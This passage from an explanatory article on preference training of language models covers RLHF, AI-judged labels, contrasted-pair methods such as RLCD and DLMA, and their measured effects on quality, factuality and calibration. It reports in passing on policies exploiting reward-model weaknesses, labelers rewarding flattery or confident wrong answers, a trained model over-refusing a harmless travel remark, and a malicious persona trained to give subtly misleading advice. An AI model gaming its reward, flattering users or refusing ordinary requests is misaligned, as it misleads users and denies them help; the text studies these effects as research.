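# Training language models on contrasted pairs of outputs, and the effect on quality, factuality and calibration

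## How preference training works and what contrasted pairs change

Preference training is a stage in making a chatbot. Developers train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better and the other as worse, and the model shifts towards answers like the better ones. In the best-known version, people read both answers and pick one. In another family of methods, developers make the two answers differ on purpose, for example by instructing a model to be harmless in one and harmful in the other, so they know which is better without asking anyone to choose. These are called contrasted pairs, and they cost far less than human judgments. Whether training on them also makes a model more accurate, or better at indicating what it does not know, depends a good deal on which difference the developers built in.

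### Learning from human comparisons

A language model begins as a predictor of text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and repeating this step gives a probability for every complete answer to a prompt. Researchers who train the model further call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a situation. Here the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action.

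Training a model to predict text is not enough to make it an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model trained only to predict text, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

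The simplest further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, explain why this is not enough. Good answers are expensive to write. Tone, politeness and harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. People also often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Another problem is that supervised fine-tuning on good answers never shows the model an answer to avoid.

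Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses comparisons instead. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early version, which trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers sampled several summaries of each post, some from the current policy and some from elsewhere, and people chose the best. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly, and the researchers could repeat the cycle. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the three-stage recipe that Lambert treats as canonical: supervised fine-tuning, then reward model training, then reinforcement learning.

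The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many models, in which a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, since political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer. It was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these properties led to the choice. The reward model has to estimate that from many such choices, and its estimate can be wrong.

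### From choices to scores, and from scores to a new policy

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number, the score $r$ of an answer. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores with choices. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

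If the first answer scores one point above the second, the chance that a person prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

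The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give 73%, and so do scores of −20 and −21. That is the chance that a person would choose the first answer over the second, not the chance that the first answer is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change any predicted choice, even if the constant is different for every prompt. So a reward model can rank answers to one prompt, but it has no absolute scale. A medical answer that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 2, and no particular score marks the point at which an answer becomes good or true.

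To train the policy, developers have it answer a fresh batch of prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which moves the policy in limited steps. PPO computes the ratio of the sampled text's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. Once that ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't increase the training objective.

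Many limited steps can still take the policy a long way, and the reward model is only an approximation. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy can drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses and are no better for the user. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training goal becomes:

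$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, typically the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 1,000 times as probable as it was at the start loses $0.1 \times \log 1000$, or about 0.69 points of reward. The penalty is meant to be large for text that the starting model would almost never have produced, because the reward model has had little chance to learn how to score it.

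### Where the labels come from

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as a smaller one. The labels are also imperfect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, stresses that they are judgments on which reasonable people may disagree, and that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Lambert adds that labelers favor long answers and answers that agree with the user. He also notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternative.

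Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the procedure but uses a language model as the judge. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, where a model received two answers and a written principle, and chose the answer that was better and closer to the principle. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. For example, judge models tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. Such consistent bias matters because it remains in a large dataset, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out.

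AI labels can also be noisy when the two answers are nearly alike. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation in which the user wants to spread a damaging claim about somebody. Two answers sampled from LLaMA-7B, a small model, both went along with the request. The AI judge still favoured one by 58% to 42%, and roughly six in ten pairs in the same dataset had a smaller margin.

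A judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula will pick the worse of two answers about 45 times in 100 if their true scores differ by 0.2 points, and about 5 times in 100 if they differ by 3. Later models are better judges than LLaMA-7B (Lambert dates reliable AI judging to GPT-4 and its successors), so the LLaMA-7B example is evidence against weak judges more than against RLAIF in general. But when two answers are equally good, even a stronger judge has no real difference to detect.

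### Two answers that differ by design

In the textbook version of RLHF or RLAIF, both answers come from the same distribution: the same policy answers the same prompt twice, and chance decides how the answers differ. With contrasted pairs the answers come from two distributions, chosen to lie apart on a stated attribute. Yang and colleagues get there with two opposed versions of the prompt; other developers use two different models, edit an existing answer, or apply a rule. The label then needs no judge. It follows from which side of the contrast an answer came from, and this is what "label by construction" means. (The acronym RLCD has two meanings: it refers here to Yang and colleagues' Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation, and not to the different method that TypeSafe announced under the same letters in September 2026, unless the text names TypeSafe.)

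To make an example pair, Lambert asked a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, then asked for a goldfish poem without that condition. The first poem becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one. Both go into the dataset under the prompt that contains the condition, because otherwise the policy could not connect the preference with the instruction. Similarly, in mathematics, a program can compare each final answer with the known solution so that a right answer can be paired with a wrong one.

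The later training steps can stay the same. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on their pairs and ran PPO with a KL penalty, as in RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs. Since only the difference in scores matters, the chosen answer does not have to be good. Yang and colleagues require only that it contrast with the rejected answer on the desired attribute and otherwise follow a similar style.

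A classifier normally learns most from examples close to the line between the two classes, and widely contrasted pairs include fewer of them. Yang and colleagues accept this because, without human labels, borderline examples are the most likely to be mislabeled. This trade-off is reasonable, but a reward model trained on wide gaps must later score ordinary answers from the policy, many of which will differ only slightly.

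The second risk is that the two outputs in a pair differ in ways their makers didn't intend. Lambert found the unconditioned goldfish poem weaker as a poem, so that pair contrasts general quality as well as first letters. A policy trained on thousands of such pairs could learn either difference.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Who labels them | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | The policy or related models, for the same prompt | People | Disagreement between people; reward for length, flattery or a confident tone |
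| RLAIF | The policy or related models, for the same prompt | A language model | Consistent bias of the judge; near-random labels when the answers are alike |
| Supervised training on good answers alone | People, or a model under helpful instructions | Nobody compares; every answer counts as good | No example of what to avoid; the policy copies any faults in the answers |
| Contrasted pairs | One or more models under two opposed conditions, or an editor who alters an answer | The construction itself, or a rule | An unintended second difference; wrong labels where the contrast failed; few borderline cases |

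### General quality, factuality and calibration

Experiments on preference training measure several outcomes, and a gain in one does not imply a gain in another. General quality is how good a judge considers an answer overall. Researchers usually measure it as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a person or a judge model prefers one system's answer to another's. Factuality is the share of an answer's checkable claims that are true, so an answer with nine true claims out of twelve checkable ones has a factuality of 75%.

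Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. Confidence can be explicit, such as a percentage or a word like "probably", or implicit, such as the probability the model assigns to its answer.

Two measures of calibration are common. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both.

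Suppose a model answers ten questions, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and gets three right in each group. Accuracy is 60% in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 percentage points in the first and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is half of 0.30, or 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81. At 60%, each right answer contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total is 2.85, and dividing by ten gives 0.285.

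Now let the model give the same ten answers and put 60% on all of them. Six of the ten are right, so the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.24. The confidence figures are now honest on average but useless for telling a right answer from a wrong one. If the model instead puts 80% on five answers of which four are right, and 40% on the five of which two are right, the ECE is again zero, but the Brier score improves to 0.20. The Brier score rewards a model for separating its good answers from its bad ones, which ECE does not. (Ten answers are enough for arithmetic and far too few for a real test, since one lucky guess in a group of five moves its accuracy by 20 points.)

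In all three cases the answers were the same, so calibration changed while accuracy did not. The two can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the model that assigned 60% confidence to every answer and got six of ten right is trained further. It now gets seven right but assigns 95% confidence to every answer. Its accuracy has improved, yet its ECE has risen from zero to 0.25 and its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.27.

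Factuality and general quality can diverge just as easily. A model can raise its factuality from 75% to 100% by cutting an answer from twelve claims to the four with the highest confidence, but the reader then loses five true statements along with the three false ones. In the other direction, a labeler who rewards confidence will prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant one. In RLHF, the reward model learns this preference and the policy learns it from the reward model, so the win rate rises while calibration gets worse.

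Contrasted pairs let developers choose which attribute to train, but they have to choose the right one. A contrast between helpful and unhelpful answers carries information about truth only to the extent that the helpful answers are also truer. To train calibrated confidence, developers need to know whether each answer is correct, so that they can prefer the confident version when it is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. If they always prefer the hedged version, the policy learns to hedge on everything, including questions it can answer correctly.

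## Making pairs with two opposed prompts

RLCD uses a single model with two opposed prompts to generate both outputs in a contrasted pair. In Yang and colleagues' tests with LLaMA models, it clearly outperformed RLAIF when a small model generated the pairs, but performed only about as well as RLAIF when a larger model did.

### From one conversation to a trained policy

In slides about the method, Yang and colleagues start from a user's remark, "Joe is so annoying". The base LLaMA model was not trained as an assistant, so they present the conversation as a script, with the label "Human" before the user's words and "Assistant" where the model should continue. They make two copies of the script, changing the last label to "Assistant (harmless)" in one and "Assistant (harmful)" in the other. The first answer is sympathetic and suggests that Joe may be having a bad day, while the second is an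 insult.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a conversation that breaks off where the assistant should speak.
2. Make two copies and add opposed descriptions of the coming answer.
3. Sample one answer to each copy from the same model.
4. Record the answer to the positive prompt as preferred.
5. Train a preference model on the pairs. (This is what the previous section called a reward model.)
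6. Run PPO with a KL penalty, using the preference model's score as the reward.

Only steps 2 to 4 are new, so a team that already runs RLAIF has little to change. RLCD also skips the judging step, in which a model reads both answers at once. That step can take a lot of compute when the answers are long.

In the conversation about ruining somebody's reputation, LLaMA-7B as a judge had to choose between two bad answers. RLCD's opposed prompts produced a clearer contrast. The answer to the positive prompt called the plan a bad idea and warned about the consequences, while the answer to the negative prompt began "By all means, please do". But the contrast can also fail. In another pair, which Yang and colleagues picked at random, a user asked how to vandalize a mailbox, and the "good" answer from LLaMA-7B was a garbled set of instructions for a prank. When LLaMA-7B wrote the answers, only 54%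 of RLCD's harmlessness labels matched those of a separate reward model trained on human preferences. When LLaMA-30B wrote them, 60% did. The figures for helpfulness were 68% and 74%. RLAIF's labels matched less often in all four cases.

### What the two prompts should have in common

Yang and colleagues give two criteria for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce answers with the desired attribute, and the two prompts should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. If the positive prompt were a polite paragraph and the negative one a curt line, the answers might also differ in length and formality.

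Yang and colleagues found that the second criterion needed more attention in practice, because RLCD is sensitive to very small hints. Many of the instructions Anthropic wrote for its AI judge mention politeness. When Yang and colleagues put similar words into their prompts, the policy soon learned to begin most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry". They removed many of these mentions to keep the comparison with RLAIF fair.

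The harmlessness task used 16 pairs of phrases, modeled on Anthropic's 16 judging instructions, with one pair drawn at random for each conversation. One pair asked for an answer "simulating a very kind person" in one prompt and "simulating a really evil person" in the other. Another contrasted a thoughtful response with a thoughtless one. The helpfulness task used a single pair, "giving a helpful response" and "giving an unhelpful response". The story outline task used three pairs, which covered how interesting the outline was, how well formed it was, and how relevant it was to the user's premise.

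The prompts also differ in how they describe earlier assistant turns, which many conversations contain. Yang and colleagues gave these turns the opposite label from the coming answer. The positive prompt labels the earlier turns "unhelpful" and the coming answer "helpful", which suggests to the model that the new answer should be better. The negative prompt reverses the labels. This method widens the contrast between the two answers, but it also means that they follow different descriptions of the same earlier turns.

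A clean contrast can still produce a bad policy if it covers the wrong attribute. In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues removed the references to helpfulness from their prompts, leaving only harm, toxicity, ethics and offense. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy less harmful than one trained with RLAIF in 80% of comparisons, but the policy often produced answers unrelated to the conversation. An irrelevant answer is seldom harmful, and the pairs provided no training signal for relevance.

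### The comparison with RLAIF and context distillation

Yang and colleagues trained the base LLaMA-7B in every case. They made the pairs with either that same model or LLaMA-30B, using about 40,000 prompts per task. With the 30B pairs, the experiment is partly a test of how well a small model can learn from a larger one.

Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with the untrained LLaMA-7B, with their own version of RLAIF (Anthropic's code and models are not public), and with context distillation. In context distillation, which Askell and colleagues described in 2021, a model answers prompts under a helpful instruction, and developers then train it to answer in the same way without the instruction. In its exact form, the training minimizes the KL divergence between the model's distribution with the instruction and its distribution without it. Yang and colleagues used a simpler form, supervised fine-tuning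 on the sampled answers. Their baseline used the same positive prompts as RLCD, but no rejected answers or reinforcement learning.

People hired through the annotation company Surge AI compared 200 pairs of final answers for each match-up, on a scale from 1 to 8. Yang and colleagues do not say how many people took part. They converted the ratings so that the two methods' scores add up to 9, which makes 4.50 a tie. GPT-4 also chose between two answers on 1,000 examples. The table gives RLCD's average human score and, in brackets, the share of comparisons judged by GPT-4 that it won.

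| RLCD against | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base LLaMA-7B, 7B pairs | 5.44 (82.8%) | 5.30 (77.0%) | 6.52 (90.7%) | 6.02 (76.0%) |
| RLAIF, 7B pairs | 5.62 (84.8%) | 4.64 (71.0%) | 5.88 (85.4%) | 5.97 (78.5%) |
| Context distillation, 7B pairs | 4.51 (69.7%) | 4.69 (67.7%) | 5.73 (89.5%) | 5.67 (71.8%) |
| Base LLaMA-7B, 30B pairs | 5.59 (78.9%) | 5.45 (78.3%) | 6.42 (81.3%) | 5.03 (55.7%) |
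| RLAIF, 30B pairs | 4.71 (60.3%) | 4.50 (55.3%) | 4.51 (47.8%) | 4.76 (35.9%) |
| Context distillation, 30B pairs | 4.80 (64.5%) | 4.88 (69.3%) | 5.72 (74.9%) | 5.78 (62.2%) |

With 7B pairs, RLCD beat RLAIF by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and by 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. With 30B pairs, it led by 4.71 to 4.29 on harmlessness and tied on helpfulness, at 4.51 to 4.49. Yang and colleagues describe RLCD as equal or better in every human comparison. The averages support this, but the paper gives no margins of error. If single ratings had a standard deviation of two points, an average of 200 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.14, so a score of 4.71 would be only one and a half standard errors above 4.5, the score for a tie. On story outlines with 30B pairs, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF in 64% of cases, while people slightly favored RLCD. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on only 59% of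 the outlines in that comparison, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

Comparing RLCD with context distillation tests what the negative prompt contributes, since both methods used the same positive prompts. On harmlessness with 7B pairs, human raters scored the two methods about equally (4.51 to 4.49), although GPT-4 chose RLCD 70% of the time. On helpfulness and outlines, RLCD won clearly with both model sizes. Some of this advantage may come from reinforcement learning rather than the rejected answers, since context distillation uses neither.

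### What produced the gain

Yang and colleagues gave RLAIF the same positive phrases that RLCD used to generate answers, but GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 81% of comparisons on harmlessness and 90% on helpfulness. They also replaced RLAIF's graded labels, such as 58% to 42%, with all-or-nothing labels like RLCD's, and RLCD still did better. So neither the wording of the positive prompt nor the form of the label explains the result with 7B pairs, and the contrast between the two prompts does seem to matter.

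In the most informative experiment, an AI judge replaced RLCD's labels by re-scoring each pair of answers with the judging prompts from RLAIF. With LLaMA-7B as both writer and judge, GPT-4 preferred the original RLCD in 86% of comparisons on harmlessness and 86% on helpfulness. LLaMA-7B could produce a better and a worse answer on request, but it could not reliably tell afterwards which was which. With LLaMA-30B, RLCD's share fell to 55% on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness, and the relabeled version won 64% of comparisons on outlines. Labeling answers by the prompt that produced them is therefore most valuable when the available judge is poor.

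Worked examples can also improve a judge without making it larger. Yang and colleagues tried showing the RLAIF judge some before it scored each pair. With 30B pairs, the resulting policy was less harmful than RLCD in 58% of comparisons, but RLCD was more helpful in 57%. Part of the improvement in harmlessness came from the policy collapsing into one stock reply. When a user mentioned having flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologized and said it wasn't sure how to help.

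The preference models were not very accurate. Yang and colleagues tested them on 2,000 human-labeled pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Preference model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B pairs | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| RLCD, 7B pairs | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| RLAIF, 30B pairs | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 30B pairs | 55.9% | 66.7% |

On harmlessness, RLAIF's models did worse than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. RLCD's models avoided this problem but did only slightly better than chance, yet people found the policy trained with them much less harmful than the base model. A plausible reason is that the test pairs were ordinary answers with small differences, while PPO only needs the reward to be roughly right on average over many samples. Some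 of the human labels may also have been wrong, as Yang and colleagues point out.

Answer length may also have contributed to RLCD's lead in human ratings. With pairs from the 7B model, RLCD's answers to the helpfulness prompts averaged 118 tokens and RLAIF's only 35. With pairs from the 30B model, the averages were 108 and 85, and RLCD no longer led in the ratings. Longer answers can be more helpful, and Yang and colleagues argue that RLCD learned this better. In their example, a question about what Thomas Edison invented, the base model named an alkaline battery, while RLCD wrote a paragraph about light bulbs, phonographs and film cameras. The ratings don't separate the value of the extra content from a preference for long answers.

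None of these experiments measured factuality or calibration. Some of the 16 phrase pairs mention honesty, for example "helpful, honest, inoffensive response" against "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response", but nobody checked whether the chosen answers were truer. The form told human raters they could go with their initial reaction. In one published example, two of the trained models gave directions to the same New York theater, but the context distillation model put it at 222 West 47th Street and the RLCD model at 222 West 45th Street. At most one of these addresses is right, and a rater relying on a first impression would have had no reason to look it up.

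Yang and colleagues list other limits. They trained only a 7B model, worked only in English, and did not try DPO. Different prompts might also give different results. They suspect they should have used milder prompts with LLaMA-30B, because a stronger model follows a hint more faithfully, which leaves even fewer borderline pairs.

### Apple's variant: scoring a pair by its probabilities

RLCD treats every pair alike, whether or not the contrast worked. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, Apple and Tsinghua University, 2024) proposed a way to check each pair without a judge. The method, DLMA, generates pairs as RLCD does, then uses the same two prompts again to score the answers.

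Let $x$ be the user's question, $p_+$ and $p_-$ the positive and negative prompts, $y_1$ the answer to the positive prompt and $y_2$ the answer to the negative one. The model $\pi$ can compute how probable each answer would be under either prompt. The score is

$$R = \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_1\mid p_-,x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_2\mid p_-,x)}$$

Suppose the first answer is 20 times as probable under the positive prompt as under the negative one, and the second is a quarter as probable. Then $R = \log 20 - \log 0.25$, or about 4.4. A score near zero means the prompts made little difference to which answer the model would write, so the label is not very reliable. A negative score suggests that the label is reversed.

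The reasoning behind the formula starts with individual tokens. If a user says "I hate my teacher" and the answer begins "That is", the next word "not" would steer the answer towards calming the user down, while "good" would steer it towards encouragement. If the prompts work as intended, "not" is more probable under the positive prompt and "good" under the negative one. Adding up the logarithms over the whole answer measures how far it leans towards the desired attribute. This assumes that the two prompts affect only that attribute, which Liu, Bai and colleagues concede may be a rather strong assumption.

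DLMA then uses the score in training. DPO normally trains the policy to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one, regardless of the pair. DLMA trains for a wider gap between the two answers when the score is high and a narrower one when it is low. It also limits the score to between -40 and 40 so that extreme values don't dominate.

The probability score judged the model's own answers much more accurately than the model did when asked directly. On 1,000 pairs that people had labeled, Llama 2 7B's choices matched the labels 57% of the time when it named the better answer in words, and 79% of the time when the score was used. The much larger Llama 2 70B reached only 66% in words. But on pairs from an existing dataset, which other models had written, the 7B score's match with people's labels dropped to 51%. The method is therefore useful mainly for checking contrasted pairs that a model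 has just made.

GPT-4 compared the final models on 2,000 prompts from each of three sets, two about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. These are the wins and losses of DLMA with Llama 2 7B; the rest were ties.

| DLMA against | PKU-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | HH-Harmless | HH-Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 56% to 8% | 59% to 21% | 48% to 14% |
| Context distillation | 42% to 15% | 51% to 22% | 43% to 18% |
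| RLCD | 43% to 25% | 41% to 27% | 39% to 21% |

DLMA also beat a model trained with DPO on human labels, by 45% to 34%, and roughly tied with full RLHF, at 40% to 38%. Against Llama 2 7B with the positive prompt still in place, it won 47% to 18%. A method that also learns from rejected answers can do better than the prompted model, which context distillation in theory cannot, because it only teaches a model to imitate its own prompted answers.

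It is less clear how much of DLMA's lead over RLCD comes from the score, because DLMA used DPO and the RLCD baseline used PPO. Liu, Bai and colleagues found that DLMA did much worse with PPO (it lost 15% to 42%). The full method beat a version that still used DPO and lacked only the score by 30% to 17%, with more than half of the comparisons tied. It beat a version that kept the score but generated both answers from the same prompt by 53% to 24%, so the opposed prompts mattered more than the scoring.

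The study doubles as an independent test of RLCD on a later model. Liu, Bai and colleagues also rated the answers with a public model that gives less harmful text lower scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the base Llama 2 7B scored 6.28, RLAIF 6.12, context distillation 3.58, RLCD 3.32 and DLMA 1.92. RLCD again did far better than RLAIF and only slightly better than context distillation, much as human raters had found for harmlessness with LLaMA-7B.

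Some of the published numbers may be unreliable. Two rows in the main table of results, both for 13B models, don't add up to 100%. Liu, Bai and colleagues also report perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, to show that training did not damage the writing. Eleven of their twelve baseline values are identical to those Yang and colleagues had published for a different base model and a partly different set of prompts. Separate experiments are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so the perplexity figures are poor evidence until somebody explains the match. DLMA's developers did not measure factuality or calibration either.

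### Opposed prompts on newer models

There is no known published rerun of the full RLCD recipe on a model from 2025 or 2026, though someone may have tried one. With today's better judges, RLCD's lead over RLAIF on pairs generated by a 7B model is unlikely to be as large. Researchers have, however, reused parts of the method.

*Icon²* (2025) comes closest to the original. To make preference data from a model's own answers, it uses two system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). One describes a "good, respectful and honest assistant", and the other describes a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. The positive prompt forbids false information, and the negative one tells the model to share it "when necessary". Truthfulness is therefore an explicit part of the contrast, which it seldom was in RLCD, but it is only one of more than a dozen items. The positive prompt also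 asks for answers that are interesting, positive and agreeable, and an agreeable answer is not always truthful. Contrasts this broad make it hard to tell which quality the policy has learned.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a one-sided version for teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests. The rejected answer was the model's ordinary response. For the chosen answer, the developers compared human-written refusals with refusals the model wrote under a system prompt. Training on the human refusals, which the model would rarely have produced itself, made it refuse too often and forget other skills, while training on its own refusals had neither side effect. This supports Yang and colleagues' second criterion, since an answer from the same model differs from the rejected one in fewer accidental ways.

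*AntiPaSTO* (2026) also uses opposed prompts, but does not generate any answers. It gives a model two prompts that differ only in the words "honest" and "dishonest", and trains on the difference between the model's internal states just before it would reply. It uses no preference pairs, so its results provide little evidence about training on contrasted answers.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, applied prompted contrasts to personality. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, produced the chosen answers by responding to prompts while playing the persona. The model to be trained produced the rejected answers by responding to the same prompts without that instruction. The answers in each pair therefore differ both in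 the instruction given and in the model that wrote them. After DPO on these pairs, the trained models wrote 12,000 texts about themselves or in conversation with themselves, and were then trained on those texts by supervised fine-tuning.

The training changed the models' default manner. In one test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer and the trained model continued the conversation. A classifier identified the persona from the continuation with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.66 and 0.84 after training on the pairs alone, and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the full training. A judge model also rated the fully trained models more coherent than models given the persona only in their prompt, in 89% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 57% for Gemma 3 4B. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the chosen answers, and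 Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity.

Maiya and colleagues also ran a test relevant to factuality, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured how often each model gave the correct option the highest probability.

| TruthfulQA score | Original | "Flourishing" persona | "Loving" persona | Malicious persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 42.9% | 45.4% | 34.1% |
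| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 44.5% | 46.6% | 35.8% |

They conclude that only the malicious persona caused notable losses. That fits the Llama and Gemma results reasonably well, but Qwen lost about seven points with each of the two benevolent personas, more than four times the standard error. Training on a contrast in attitude did not make the models reliably more accurate, even though the flourishing persona was meant to tell people hard truths.

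The malicious persona lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8 to 19 points on all three models. Its constitution specified plausible advice that would mislead the user, so many of the chosen answers were subtly wrong. The scores were measured after the full training, and we can't tell how much of the drop the pairs alone caused. Still, of the three personas, this was the only one whose chosen answers were designed to differ from the rejected ones in truthfulness, and the only one that moved the score in the same direction on every model.

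## Making pairs with different models, edited answers or written rules

With opposed prompts, one model writes both answers. The contrast can also come from a second model, an editor or a written rule. The labels from these methods can be almost certainly correct or little better than a guess, depending on the method and who applies it.

### A stronger model against a weaker one

To make pairs from two models, developers send the same prompt to both and label the stronger model's answer as chosen. They usually treat the larger model as the stronger one. A model with 3 billion parameters (3B) should on average write better answers than a 1.5B model from the same family, but the smaller model's answer will sometimes be better, and then the label is wrong.

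Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the chosen answers don't need to come from a very strong model. They claim that a policy can improve by training on pairs whose chosen answers are no better than its own, as long as those answers are better than the rejected ones. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers.

Their simplest test used bold section headings, which a program can count. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer. In a typical pair, the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, both fewer than the model's average.

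| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings brought the number of headings in the model's answers down towards three. DPO on the same answers raised it far above three, until nearly every word became a heading, because the pairs favoured more headings without indicating how many were enough.

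Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer makes everything in it more probable, including its mistakes. Preference training also makes the rejected answer less probable, so the two effects largely cancel for a mistake that appears in both. Training therefore acts mainly on the difference between the answers, and a strong policy may be able to move further in the direction of that difference than either answer does.

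Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Here a model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and the teacher that supplies the rejected ones. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy. Training can improve the student if

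$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error. Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.8 and the teachers have 0.5 and 0.3. Both teachers are much worse than the student, but the left side is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the student can still improve if $s$ is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and $s$ is usually close to zero. Training must also stop in time, before the student starts to fit the teachers' errors.

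The condition suggests that the method should fail when, for example, the policy already writes answers that are too long and the stronger teacher writes longer answers than the weaker one. In that case $s$ is large, and training will make the policy's answers even longer.

### From a small test to a full training recipe

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3. Its developers had used strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, to answer 271,000 prompts, and had paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, an 8B model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. They took the chosen answers from one small model and the rejected answers from a smaller one, and used no judge. Generating the data with a 3B model took about 6% of the original computation.

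The table shows the average score over 11 benchmarks and the scores on two that relate to factuality, TruthfulQA and PopQA (a test of factual recall).

| Preference data | Average | TruthfulQA | PopQA | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 46.8 | 29.6 | |
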